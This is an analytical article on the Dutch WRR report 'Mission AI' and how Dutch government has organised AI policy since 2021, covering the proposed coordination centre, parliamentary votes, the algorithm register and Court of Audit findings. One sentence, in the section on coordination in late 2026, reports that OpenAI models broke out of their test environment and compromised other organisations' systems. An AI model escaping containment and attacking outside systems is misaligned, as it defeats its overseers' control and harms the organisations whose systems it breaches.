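# The WRR report "Mission AI" and its proposals for organising Dutch government around AI

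## What the report is and what it found in Dutch government

*Opgave AI*, by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), is a report on artificial intelligence from the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR). The council presented it to the prime minister in November 2021. An English edition, *Mission AI*, by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, came out in 2023. Both editions make ten recommendations on how Dutch society should absorb AI, and a final one on how government should organise itself to do so. The final recommendation is to build a "policy infrastructure", meaning a lasting set of bodies, procedures and responsibilities for AI policy, starting with a coordination centre backed by a standing group of ministers.

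### The request, the authors and the two editions

The WRR is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that involve several policy fields. It started provisionally in 1972 and has had a legal basis since 1976. The King appoints its members, who are university professors. The council normally picks its own subjects.

This time the cabinet chose the subject. The state secretary for economic affairs submitted the request on 11 June 2018, according to the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* by Blok (2021), the minister who later sent the report to parliament. Thirteen ministers and state secretaries from nine ministries backed the request, according to Oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI*, an interview with the council's chair. The WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële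 Intelligentie* (2018), the record of a kick-off meeting that October, lists the cabinet's reasons. The cabinet hoped that AI would help to predict crime and health risks and to keep pupils from dropping out of school. It worried about discrimination, unwanted steering of citizens' behaviour, and how far anyone could check and correct such systems. More than seventy people attended the meeting, including the prime minister for part of the time, and one speaker pointed out that the Netherlands still had no national AI strategy.

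The cabinet asked for research into the impact of AI on public values, the interests such as privacy, equality, safety and democratic control that people expect government to protect. It also asked whether government needed additional instruments to use the opportunities of AI and deal with the problems. In the Dutch report, Prins and colleagues answer this second question by recommending a policy infrastructure, because government also needed an organisation to support the instruments. The English edition leaves out the cabinet's request, so someone who reads only that version could easily take this final recommendation for an afterthought.

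Six people prepared the Dutch report, which the whole council published in its name. Corien Prins, the chair and a professor of law and information technology, led the work with Mark Bovens, another council member. Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers coordinated the project, and Eline de Jong and Monique Steijns worked on it as staff. The team spoke with more than 170 outside experts. The English edition lists three names. According to its preface, it was adapted for an international audience but not updated, so with one exception it describes Dutch government as it was in 2021.

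Blok sent the report to parliament on 8 December 2021 but left the substantive response to the next cabinet, citing the report's size, the complexity of its subject and the number of recommendations.

### AI as a system technology

The report's argument rests on classifying AI as a "system technology", the WRR's term for a technology such as electricity that turns up everywhere, keeps improving, prompts inventions in other fields and changes society as a whole. The first three features come from the academic literature on "general purpose technologies", which usually gives the steam engine, the combustion engine and the computer as examples. The word "system" is the WRR's own addition. It refers both to the many other technologies that AI depends on, such as chips, data and networks, and to the effects on society at large, which the council thought nobody could list in advance. Officials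 put the label first when they summarised the report for their minister in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy's *Kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport "Opgave AI"* (2022).

After the classification, the WRR turns to the history of railways and electricity. Private companies built the first railways in Britain and the United States. Governments then regulated the railways, and in many European countries they ended up running the trains. Governments also built the electricity networks. In both cases the state's role grew, and new arrangements emerged to coordinate the new work.

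Road transport is the Dutch example of how government institutions develop around a technology. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, took on the motorways. The Netherlands Vehicle Authority came to handle vehicle registration and driving licences, an inspectorate to oversee the safety of taxis, buses and other road transport, and a separate office to examine drivers. The WRR expected a similar pattern for AI and concluded that government should start building these institutions now. It did not think they would hold the technology back. Sheikh and colleagues argue that without roadworthiness tests, seat belts, insurance and traffic rules, driving would be far more dangerous and probably less popular.

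The modest version of the claim, that government will do more about AI and will need bodies to do it, seems safe, but it hardly depends on the analogy with earlier technologies. The EU AI Act, then still a draft, was already going to oblige every member state to designate supervisory authorities, and the WRR conceded that the Netherlands would have to build something in any case. The council was looking for patterns in history, but it denied that history must repeat itself and wrote that AI differs from its predecessors.

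The choice of cases is a weakness. Railways, electricity and cars all needed land, physical networks and public space, which made state involvement almost automatic. The computer is on the WRR's list of system technologies and is the one most closely related to AI, yet the passage on new public bodies omits it. The computer's equivalent of Rijkswaterstaat is hard to identify. Data protection authorities are perhaps the closest, but they supervise only one kind of use. A sceptic could fairly read the computer as a case in which the state's role grew by spreading through existing bodies. Sheikh and colleagues record a related objection in a footnote. Alessandro Nuvolari criticises writers on general purpose technologies for studying single technologies rather than blocks of them, such as semiconductors, computers, software and network equipment together. The WRR's concept of a "system" partly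 answers this objection, though most of its historical examples are still single technologies.

The road bodies are also an odd model for what the WRR later proposed. Each has a concrete job, whether maintaining, registering, inspecting or examining, and none exists to connect ministries. Rijkswaterstaat is older than the car, so the Dutch responded to the car partly by giving an existing agency more work. If anything, the example supports extending existing bodies and adding specialised ones as problems become clear. The case for a coordination centre therefore has to rest on the condition of Dutch government in 2021.

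The WRR wants government to start early because of a dilemma it sets out in the report's first chapter. Rules are fairly easy to impose on a young technology, but nobody yet understands its effects. By the time the effects are clear, earlier decisions and powerful companies make correction difficult. That is a good reason to act early, regardless of what happened with roads. However, the WRR was thinking in decades. It cited the long wait for self-driving cars as proof of inflated expectations, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities. If AI spreads faster than the car did, the case for starting early is stronger, but the car's history is a poorer guide to which body government will need, and when.

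### Five tasks and eleven recommendations

The WRR drew five tasks for government and society from the same history, each with its own question. Demystification is about what people mean by AI, contextualisation about how the technology will work in practice, engagement about who should be involved, regulation about which rules are necessary, and positioning about how the Netherlands relates to other countries. The WRR made two recommendations for each task. The last column below marks those that concern the organisation of government itself, a distinction the WRR did not make.

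| No. | Task | Recommendation, shortened | Organisation of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demystification | Make learning about AI an explicit goal of government's work | Yes |
| 2 | Demystification | Promote public "AI literacy", starting with algorithm registers | Yes, through the registers |
| 3 | Contextualisation | Choose a national "AI identity" (priority domains) and adapt the technical surroundings there | No |
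| 4 | Contextualisation | Set up training and certification for people who work with AI | Partly, for civil servants |
| 5 | Engagement | Strengthen the capacity of civil society organisations on AI | No |
| 6 | Engagement | Ensure feedback between developers, users and the people affected | Partly, for government's own systems |
| 7 | Regulation | Link AI rules to the wider "digital living environment" and set a broad legislative agenda | Yes, including the monitoring role of regulators |
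| 8 | Regulation | Use legislation to steer surveillance, the public–private imbalance and concentration of power | Partly, through public control of core digital facilities |
| 9 | Positioning | Strengthen competitiveness through "AI diplomacy", above all within the EU | No |
| 10 | Positioning | Build the knowledge to defend the country against information warfare and exported "digital dictatorship" | No |
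| Final | All five | Build a policy infrastructure, starting with a coordination centre anchored in a ministerial subcommittee | Yes |

### Dutch government in 2021

Two affairs influenced the Dutch debate while the council was writing. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used algorithms to look for fraudulent claims and wrongly accused thousands of parents. The scandal eventually brought down the third Rutte government. The second affair concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a fraud-detection system originally called "Black Box", which a court prohibited. Parliament's inquiry into the benefits scandal prompted a motion in January 2021 for a public register of government algorithms. The WRR considered the scandal a tragic example of too little feedback and critical reflection on what a system produces. It also thought government had reacted by becoming hesitant about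 algorithms in general, a "technophobic" reflex that made it miss chances to improve its work. In the council's account, neither affair came from ministries failing to coordinate, so the two affairs support the case for feedback and outside checks much more directly than the case for a coordination centre.

The government already had an AI policy by then. In October 2019, Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, presented the Strategic Action Plan for AI as the cabinet's overall approach. Two letters to parliament accompanied it. The Dutch government's *Beleidsbrief AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019) covered opportunities and risks for values rooted in human rights, and the other letter covered safeguards for government's own data analysis.

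Around this policy Prins and colleagues found a number of forums that could serve as the beginnings of a policy infrastructure:

- Several ministries had their own digital departments, such as the Digital Government and Digital Economy directorates.
- The ministries of Economic Affairs, the Interior and Justice had recently formed a partnership on digitalisation. They were jointly responsible for the national digitalisation strategy of 2018 and its updates in 2020 and 2021.
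- An interdepartmental working group had helped to prepare the action plan and the cabinet's position on public values and human rights. It was probably the group whose creation Computable reported, after advice from the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology.
- Another working group brought government inspectorates and market regulators together on AI.
- A recently revised system of chief information officers worked on "digital transformation" across central government. Alongside it ran an action plan for information management, with a government commissioner of its own.
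- The House of Representatives had had a permanent committee for Digital Affairs since 2021.

The English edition differs on two points. It describes the system of chief information officers as a committee, and credits that committee with the action plan and the commissioner. It also adds a state secretary for digitalisation at the Interior ministry, a post introduced with the new government in 2022. The verdict that follows is unchanged from 2021, so it does not take that post into account.

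"Mission AI" found that many parts of government were running into questions about AI and had only a limited idea of what to do with them. Some were in touch with one another as they looked for answers, but there was no structural coordination. Researchers and advisers had meanwhile produced inventories of AI in government and studies of the public values at stake. According to the Dutch text, many of these studies end up among a fragmented set of bodies that are all involved and all responsible. In the English translation, the studies only "highlight" the fragmentation. The Dutch version is the more useful criticism because it explains why the WRR wanted knowledge to be gathered in a permanent, structured way and the results shared widely.

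The report gives little evidence for this diagnosis, which takes up about two paragraphs. The WRR names no study that went unread and no question that two ministries answered differently. But it was well placed to know, because it consulted officials from eleven ministries and staff of regulators for data protection, competition and financial markets. The inventory of forums also supports the diagnosis, since three ministries had a partnership on digitalisation while nine had asked for the advice. It remains unclear whether the lack of coordination led to duplicated work, contradictory policy or just slow learning. The remedy depends on the answer, because a centre without policymaking power can spread knowledge far more easily than it can settle a disagreement between ministers.

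## A coordination centre and a ministerial subcommittee

The WRR tried to get round that limit by giving the centre ministers' backing. Its final recommendation combines a coordination centre for AI, which would gather knowledge and bring officials together, with a ministerial subcommittee, which would act on the centre's findings. Such a subcommittee is a standing group of ministers that prepares the full cabinet's decisions on one subject. The cabinet adopted neither and relied instead on a new committee of senior civil servants. In April 2023 the House of Representatives voted against the centre.

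### What the WRR proposed

The WRR gave the centre four functions. As a platform, it would help government bodies work together on making, carrying out and evaluating policy, and it would be the contact point for international organisations, above all the EU. Under its knowledge function, it would find out which AI projects were under way inside and outside government. Under "facilitation", it would help carry out the report's other recommendations, for example by developing an AI licence for civil servants and gathering information on regulatory problems. The fourth function, "positioning", describes the centre's place in government rather than a task. The centre would be an independent body under one or more ministries and would draw on knowledge from universities and industry.

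The most concrete product would be a yearly monitor of the state of AI in the Netherlands. The WRR modelled it on the Monitor of Well-being, a yearly statistical report that parliament reviews. The AI monitor would show government where people needed training and where projects were getting stuck, and parliament would review it every year too. This matters for a body without formal power, because a minister can ignore an internal memo more easily than a published report that is due for debate.

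A council of prominent outside experts would meet from time to time to advise the centre and government in general. The Netherlands already has an independent body that falls under a ministry. The CPB, the government's economic forecaster, belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs but publishes its own conclusions. That precedent shows that independent analysis is possible within a ministry, but it is less reassuring for a centre that must also persuade the ministry funding it to cooperate.

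At first the centre would make no policy. The WRR thought the centre might later help to prepare policy, and perhaps to formulate and carry it out, but did not specify what would have to happen first. In the meantime, the subcommittee would turn the centre's findings into decisions. The Cyber Security Council, an advisory body of officials, business people and experts, had already asked for a ministerial subcommittee on cyber resilience. The WRR adopted the idea and widened the remit to all digital issues that need a joint decision, including AI.

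In slides for parliament's digital affairs committee, Prins and colleagues replaced "positioning" with a signalling function, which meant putting developments on the political agenda. They also presented the centre as the official contact point under the draft EU AI Act, and told the committee that the centre would in effect help it prepare its debates. That was a good way to interest MPs, but it would put the centre in the awkward position of working under a minister while briefing the MPs who question that minister.

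### Why not a ministry or an algorithm authority

Others were proposing bigger bodies at the time: a ministry for digitalisation that would include AI, and a single supervisor for algorithms. The WRR called both premature because their added value was unclear, they might overlap with existing organisations, and setting them up would take a lot of time and money. Its stronger argument against the single supervisor was that deciding which algorithms are permissible would require one body to know the rules and habits of fields as different as healthcare, mobility and defence, which the WRR considered nearly impossible.

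The argument about expertise is convincing, and it does not apply to the coordination centre, which would not decide what is permissible. The argument about overlap is a bigger problem for the WRR because critics can also use it against the centre, as the minister of economic affairs later did.

The WRR also looked at other countries and found that only the United Arab Emirates had a ministry for AI. Denmark had an agency for digital affairs, and several other countries had a minister or junior minister for them. The Dutch proposal most resembled the United Kingdom's Office for Artificial Intelligence, which fell under two departments and had an independent council of experts beside it. The WRR credited the British office with two sets of guidance, on buying AI and on using it in the public sector. This shows that such an office can produce useful guidance, but the WRR did not examine whether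 it improved coordination between British departments.

### The cabinet's answer

The cabinet replied on 7 October 2022, eleven months after the report came out. Six ministers and state secretaries signed the covering letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022). They agreed that AI is a system technology and that no single ministry could deal with it. They also pointed to the new cabinet post of state secretary for digitalisation, held by Alexandra van Huffelen at the Interior ministry. She was responsible for the main lines of digital policy and for ensuring that it protected public values.

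In an annex responding to the recommendations, the cabinet saw value in more coordination but did not explicitly accept or reject the coordination centre. It then described the Official Committee on Digitalisation (Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, ACD), which had started that summer. Nearly all ministries send a director-general, the head of one of their main divisions. The committee advises the full cabinet and its existing subcommittees, so the cabinet evidently saw no need for a new subcommittee. The cabinet hoped that ministries would bring their strategic documents to the ACD and get better advice from it.

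AI is only one of the ACD's subjects, so the cabinet added three activities to support it:

- All ministries would meet regularly about AI, to tell each other what they were doing and exchange knowledge.
- Officials would systematically collect information and warning signs from executive agencies, regulators, central government's chief information officer and outside parties, and help them to get in touch with one another.
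- Officials would keep track of research and policy initiatives on AI that mattered to government.

This covers much of the WRR's platform function and some of its knowledge function, but the yearly monitor is missing. The covering letter promised yearly monitoring only of digital skills, media literacy and knowledge of technology. When MPs asked what this monitoring involved, Van Huffelen explained that the University of Amsterdam was developing a monitor of people's digital skills. Such a monitor cannot show which ministries use AI, or what goes wrong when they do.

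### An illustration: what to demand from suppliers

A hypothetical case helps show the difference between the two designs. Three executive agencies, one that pays benefits, one that inspects food and one that examines drivers, are each about to buy an AI system from a private company. Each wants to know what access to the supplier's data and algorithms it should demand in the contract.

| Function | Through the proposed centre | Through the ACD and its supporting activities |
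|---|---|---|
| Platform | The agencies ask the centre, which notices that they have the same question and brings them together with regulators and policy officials. | The agencies ask their own ministries, or officials pick up the question while collecting signals. The AI meeting of all ministries spots the overlap if somebody raises it. |
| Knowledge | The centre compares existing contracts and reports in the yearly monitor how often government can inspect what it buys. | Officials keep track of relevant research. Parliament learns of the problem if a minister writes about it. |
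| Facilitation | The centre drafts a model clause and notes where the law falls short. | One ministry volunteers to draft a clause, or the directors-general give somebody the job. |
| Positioning | The expert council comments on the draft. If ministries disagree about the cost, the dispute goes to the new subcommittee. | Outside parties give their views. If ministries disagree, the directors-general try to settle it and otherwise advise an existing subcommittee or the full cabinet. |

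The centre would probably be better at noticing the question and writing up the answer, because that would be its daily work. The ACD could well be faster at getting agencies to use the clause, because its members run the divisions that would have to tell them to, whereas the centre could only recommend it. The centre would therefore be the better remedy when agencies were each solving the same problem alone, and the ACD when ministries disagreed about the answer.

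Outside advice is a weak spot of the ACD route in this case. The cabinet named the Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership dating from 2019, as one of the parties from which officials would collect signals. It wanted such partnerships to include both suppliers and users of AI. Suppliers would therefore give some of the advice on what government may demand from them.

### The committee debate of January 2023

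Four MPs attended the debate on the cabinet's reply on 25 January 2023, according to the House of Representatives' *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). The minister of economic affairs, Micky Adriaansens, accepted the WRR's aim but argued that three other arrangements made a separate centre unnecessary. The ACD strengthened cooperation between ministries, the AI Coalition did so between government and some 500 outside organisations, and a new directorate at the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) would coordinate the regulators. She later added that moving coordination to an outside body would also move the responsibility there, and that the cabinet had chosen to keep it.

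That second argument would be strong against a fully independent agency. It is much weaker against the centre the WRR described, which would have left responsibility where it was because it would have fallen under a ministry, made no policy at first and reported to a group of ministers.

Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing opposition party, asked why a government would request advice and then not follow it. Adriaansens replied that the report and the policy had developed in parallel, with a change of cabinet in between, and that the cabinet might not have connected the two well enough. Her explanation only partly fits the dates. The AI Coalition was two years old when the WRR reported, and the WRR still found no structural coordination. The ACD started more than six months after the report, and the AP's directorate was so new that the minister admitted its way of working still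 had to take shape. Two of her three steps therefore came after the advice, and they look more like a partial response to it than a parallel development.

Van Weerdenburg called the cabinet's eighteen-page reply window dressing and said it listed plans, partnerships and agendas as if they were results. She said even the post of state secretary for digitalisation was hardly new, since a predecessor had done the same work without the title. When the chair pressed her, she conceded that the new algorithm supervisor was something real. Her main worry was that parliament could not see what happened inside committees of officials and had to rely on ministers' letters about them. She wanted an independent centre open to everyone.

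Van Weerdenburg's best point was her complaint about visibility, which the yearly monitor would have addressed. Adriaansens offered yearly progress reports on the cabinet's digital economy strategy and asked MPs to judge those first, but a minister would write them. The body Van Weerdenburg wanted, which would press the minister, was much more forceful than the one the WRR proposed.

Queeny Rajkowski, an MP for the VVD, the prime minister's party, thought that a coordination centre sounded good but that the work was already happening in another form, through top-level meetings of officials across ministries. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, also in the governing coalition, asked for an expertise centre that would combine economic, social, legal, technical and ethical knowledge. The minister referred her to the AI Coalition and its regional hubs. She answered that these lacked a link with government,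 and the minister replied that many ministries took part. Her request remained largely unanswered, because taking part in the AI Coalition does not give government a place to keep its own knowledge.

### The vote on motion 996

On 28 March 2023, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) put a motion to the full House, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (parliamentary file 26643, no. 996). It asked the government to adopt and carry out the WRR's recommendation for a coordination centre and to report on progress soon. The motion does not mention the ministerial subcommittee, the half of the proposal that would have given the centre's findings political weight.

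According to the House of Representatives' record of the plenary debate, *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Adriaansens advised against the motion. She repeated her three tracks and thought this was not the moment to add a centre to them. Van Weerdenburg replied that she did not want another body, and that the existing players could form the centre as long as somebody had the job of pressing the minister to make progress. Adriaansens promised to monitor whether the structure worked, but set no date or criteria for doing so.

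The House rejected the motion on 4 April 2023. The House of Representatives' *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) lists the parties:

| Vote | Parties and members |
|---|---|
| For | PVV, SP, GroenLinks, PvdA, PvdD, SGP, DENK, Volt, JA21, BBB, BIJ1, the Van Haga group, the Den Haan group, and the independent members Gündoğan and Omtzigt |
| Against | VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie and FVD |

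The first four parties in the second row formed the coalition. They voted against the centre, while the whole opposition except FVD voted for it. D66 voted against it two months after asking for an expertise centre. Because the vote split almost entirely between coalition and opposition, it is weak evidence of what MPs thought of the idea. On the same day nearly everyone, including D66 and the VVD, supported a motion asking the cabinet for an integrated vision on new AI products such as generative AI.

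On 24 October 2023 the House adopted another motion by Van Weerdenburg, which stated that AI belongs in the portfolio of the minister or state secretary responsible for digitalisation. Only the CDA voted against, according to the House of Representatives' *Stemmingen moties Digitaliserende overheid* (2023). Until then Adriaansens had led on the digital economy and Van Huffelen on the broader digital agenda, and they had defended the reply to the WRR together.

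### Coordination in late 2026

Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, now speaks for the cabinet on AI. *De agenda van staatssecretaris Willemijn Aerdts* (Beelen, 2026) is an interview with her from about ten weeks after she took the post. She works at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate, whereas Van Huffelen was at the Interior. On 6 November 2026 Aerdts sent parliament a 28-page vision on AI (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). The *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the claim that AI can profoundly change society, the economy, work, government and national security, which is close to the WRR's starting point five years earlier.

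A responsible state secretary covers mainly the political side of positioning, one of the WRR's four functions, because somebody in government is now in charge of the subject. This is a weaker arrangement than a subcommittee, because a state secretary ranks below a minister and cannot overrule colleagues in other ministries, whereas a subcommittee includes those colleagues. The ACD is a committee of civil servants and does not automatically end when the cabinet changes, so officials may still do much of the preparation, but they cannot decide in place of ministers.

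The vision comes with €120 million for AI infrastructure, safety and support for small and medium-sized businesses, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). This is a form of facilitation, though the WRR was thinking at least as much of helping government itself. A vision is a poor substitute for the knowledge function, because it sets out a cabinet's aims once, while the monitor was supposed to record each year what had happened.

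The platform function includes keeping track of which bodies to contact. In September 2026 the senator Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, put questions about autonomous AI agents to Aerdts and the ministers of Defence, the Interior, Justice and Foreign Affairs. OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment that year and compromised other organisations' systems. Nicolaï asked which Dutch and European bodies have the power to detect, investigate, limit and stop such a threat. Senators often address several ministers together, and the question was partly rhetorical, but it is a basic one, and a centre that served as a contact point would be the obvious place to keep the answer.

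Outside advice has reached the cabinet without a standing council. In the *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), published on the same day as the vision, the cabinet replied to two plans from outside government. Six weeks earlier, the *Reactie op de initiatiefnota 'Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI'* (2026) had answered proposals by Volt, a small pro-European party. The ZZD-coalitie, a campaign group for careful digitalisation, complains that the vision follows a narrow set of interests, including those two plans, and that society and experts went unheard. The group has its own proposals to defend, including councils for citizen participation, but it has identified a real weakness. Advice by invitation or initiative favours whoever is organised enough to write a plan. The WRR's council of prominent experts would have been a steadier source of advice, though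 not necessarily a broader one.

Reijner (2026), in *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie*, reported on 10 November that MPs from parties across the political spectrum also wanted more coordination of digital policy and found the cabinet vague about it. An exchange about AI camera glasses illustrated how scattered responsibilities were. The demand was strongest on cyber resilience, for which the Cyber Security Council had wanted a ministerial subcommittee before the WRR took up the idea.

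## Building knowledge inside government

The WRR's coordination centre would have collected what ministries and agencies know about AI, so its usefulness would have depended on how much they knew. Four other recommendations (1, 2, 4 and 6) cover how officials would acquire that knowledge, through learning, algorithm registers, training and feedback. The cabinet agreed with most of what they proposed in 2022. The register has made the most visible progress, although the government has since backed away from making it compulsory.

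### Learning as a goal

The WRR recommended making learning an explicit goal of government (recommendation 1) to correct two reflexes. One is "technosolutionism", choosing a technology before asking what it is for. The council's example was the Dutch coronavirus tracing app. The government announced the app early in the pandemic as an important part of its response, after which nobody asked what it would contribute or whether doctors and community health services would prefer something non-technical. A competition to build the app then produced no entry that met the conditions. The other is a "technophobic" reflex, which the council saw after the childcare benefits scandal and SyRI.

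These examples are not equally serious, since the app only led to disappointment. Caution after the benefits scandal seems sensible rather than reflexive, at least for systems that search for fraud. The WRR's complaint is fairer for tasks such as searching documents, where the scandal is a poor reason to hesitate.

The WRR proposed that government start by recruiting talent and training staff so that technical and non-technical officials could ask each other the right questions. Agencies would also archive the information that AI processes generate, pass knowledge on to new colleagues, and secure access to suppliers' data and algorithms in their contracts. They would settle all this before starting a large project. They would then start small, evaluate in short cycles and scale up afterwards, rather than give one big IT project a large budget and a fixed delivery date. The contracts are especially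 important because an agency without access to a supplier's algorithm will struggle to evaluate it, however well trained its staff are.

The cabinet endorsed the recommendation and pointed to existing programmes:

- The I-Strategy 2021–2025, central government's digital plan, promised up-to-date courses for officials, cooperation with universities and a single framework to replace scattered guidelines on algorithms.
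- RADIO, the government's academy for digitalisation, had held a webinar on algorithms for senior managers and masterclasses on AI for the Ministry of Social Affairs. It was expanding its online courses.
- The Interior ministry's innovation budget paid for digital projects, which the cabinet offered as an example of starting small.

The I-Strategy and the innovation budget predated the WRR's report, so the cabinet was mostly relabelling what it already did. Its response to recommendation 1 left out archiving and contracts. It suggested using open-source software to get around suppliers' secrecy, which may help with new purchases but does little for closed systems already in use. In a footnote, the cabinet also admitted that specialists were scarce and that government could not quickly make up the shortage.

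Two initiatives from 2026 come closer to the WRR's proposals. In April the Dutch government (2026) described trials of GPT-NL, a language model that the research institute TNO trained on lawfully obtained Dutch data. One trial is an assistant that helps officials write clearer letters, and another answers residents' questions about their municipality. The government will offer the model more widely once it is good enough. This is the kind of small start the WRR recommended, and it could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

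The other initiative is a Netherlands Digital Service with its own technical staff. According to the Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a July letter to parliament, the service would start that summer by working with other government bodies on priority projects. It covers government IT in general and began with temporary money and existing staff. The cabinet will not decide on its permanent tasks, mandate and funding until 2027.

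### Room for mistakes

The WRR wanted executive agencies to be able to experiment without immediately having to answer for it politically. It added that mistakes must not harm public values, but did not explain how an agency could guarantee that beforehand.

Starting small limits how many people a bad system can hurt, but a parent wrongly flagged for fraud is harmed just as much in a small trial. Short evaluation cycles also have limits, as the WRR shows under recommendation 6. If an algorithm advises on which level of schooling suits a pupil, the data needed to judge the advice arrive years later. Even then the answer may be unclear, since a pupil who does better than predicted may simply have worked harder. The council also criticises real-life experiments that go ahead without the explicit consent of the people involved, which include some of those for which an agency would most like political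 cover.

A workable rule would allow more room for error when a mistake does little harm and can be undone. A program that turns speech into text can make mistakes as long as somebody corrects the transcript. If a system selects people for investigation, an official should check its output before acting on it, and parliament should be able to ask about the system from its first day of use. The cabinet agreed that government must learn from mistakes without violating citizens' rights, but it offered no such rule for doing so.

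### What the Court of Audit found

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, published *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a first overview of the government's AI systems. The full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), describes the method. The court selected 70 organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses and asked each to list the AI systems it used or had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied, and the court held longer interviews with 11. It excluded military and national security systems, as well as officials' use of AI on their own initiative. It did not check whether the answers were correct or complete.

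| What the organisations reported | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Total | 433 |
| Experiments under way | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| In use | 120 |
| Status unknown | 5 |
| Rated high risk under the EU AI Act | 30 |
| Published in the national algorithm register | 22 |

The police used the most systems (23), followed by the Employee Insurance Agency (10). Only eight organisations used more than three systems. About two-thirds of the systems were mainly for internal processes, where the WRR's call for room to experiment is easiest to accept.

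For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. This is the best evidence that recommendation 1 had not taken hold, because it is hard to learn from a system if nobody decided what it was for. The figures on ended systems are further evidence of this, and suggest that starting small was easier than scaling up. The organisations thought that 82 of the 141 ended systems had performed as expected or better, but had stopped using them, for instance because they lacked the capacity to develop them further.

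The court found no demonstrable risk assessment for 54% of the 433 systems. Organisations had made none for 28%, and for the other 26% it was unknown whether they had. The 54% also includes experiments and systems no longer in use. More worryingly, nobody had assessed the risks of a third of the systems that the organisations themselves rated as high risk. They may also have rated some systems' risk too low, since the court saw an incentive to avoid the high-risk category and its strict requirements.

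Central government had no common instrument for weighing risks, so the organisations used anything from privacy tests to their own analyses. A later evaluation for the Interior ministry examined one of the available instruments, which assesses an algorithm's effects on human rights. According to the Dutch government, the evaluation found that these assessments varied greatly in depth.

### The algorithm register

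Recommendation 2 is to promote "AI literacy", a basic public understanding of what AI can and cannot do. The WRR wanted government to begin by being open about its own algorithms. Amsterdam already had a register of algorithms for parking enforcement, nuisance reports, illegal subletting and crowd monitoring. Residents could look up what data the city had used to train each algorithm, how officials used the output and how they dealt with bias. Utrecht and Rotterdam had followed.

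The WRR said a register would add real value only if it started a conversation about AI between the people who use it and the people it affects. That would depend on the quality of the entries, society's capacity to use them, and how officials responded when somebody found a problem. The council therefore wanted periodic reviews.

In 2022 the cabinet promised a national register and said it would eventually make registration a legal duty for government bodies. The register opened that December. The figures below come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), a letter from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

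| Date | Algorithms in the national register |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 |
| Mid-February 2024 | 291 |
| 1 January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 |

By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the algorithm register, but their contributions were very uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. Nobody knows how complete the register is, because there is no reliable count of the algorithms that belong in it.

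In 2025 the Ministry of Finance counted 84 "impactful" algorithms at the tax administration, which had published 35 entries in the algorithm register. The separate benefits service expected to finish only in 2026. The Ministry of Education aimed to finish in July 2026 but warned that it could take longer if it found more algorithms than expected. The state secretary for defence, Tuinman, called the register valuable but gave more weight to operational effectiveness.

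MPs asked in January 2025 whether the time had come for the legal duty. The Ministry of the Interior replied in September that it was not (yet) the right time. By then the ministries had promised, after several motions in parliament, to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The Interior ministry preferred to develop its guidance on algorithms into a standard that independent IT auditors could use to check an organisation. It also asked central government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register.

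The 2022 pledge therefore remains unfulfilled, and registration under national policy depends on agreements and repeated questions from MPs. The ministry's concern about quality is reasonable, since a legal duty could easily produce hundreds of useless entries, and the audit service's test is the sort of review the WRR wanted. But audits do little about organisations that publish nothing. A legal duty would help most with the municipalities whose pages are empty and with ministries that have other priorities.

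There is less evidence of the conversation. The ministry observed that the Algorithm Register, though meant primarily for citizens, increasingly serves government bodies, regulators and researchers. A typical entry describes a decision tree that the health inspectorate uses to prioritise new care providers, and lists the type of impact assessment and whether the algorithm is in use. This helps researchers, but a care provider would have to suspect that an algorithm was involved before looking for the entry.

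### Training and the AI licence

Recommendation 4 is based on the observation that a good system can still fail because of how people use it. People who are used to an algorithm being right tend to stop questioning it, especially under pressure. The WRR gives the example of a Dutch police system that sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft. The system had learned that thefts occur where people gather, as they do in parks, but cars are not allowed there. An officer with common sense would ignore that advice, but it is much harder to know when to trust a surprising prediction that could be correct.

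The WRR proposed certifying people as well as products, possibly through an "AI licence". This would apply to those who actively work with AI or are responsible for its use, just as electricians need a qualification but people who switch on a lamp do not. Training would be mainly practical and cover emergency procedures, followed by refresher courses. The WRR left open whether the licence should be compulsory and whether the developer, the organisation or the individual user should hold it.

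The cabinet agreed that the interaction between people and AI deserved attention, but it did not propose a licence. It relied on the draft EU AI Act, which would require users of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to someone with suitable competence, training and authority. European standards would later clarify what "suitable" meant. In the House of Representatives committee debate of January 2023, Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD supported a more ambitious idea from two mathematicians in Delft, who wanted to create a profession of "AI engineers" trained and tested on values and human rights as well as code. Their proposal was aimed at the people who build AI systems, rather than the users in the police example.

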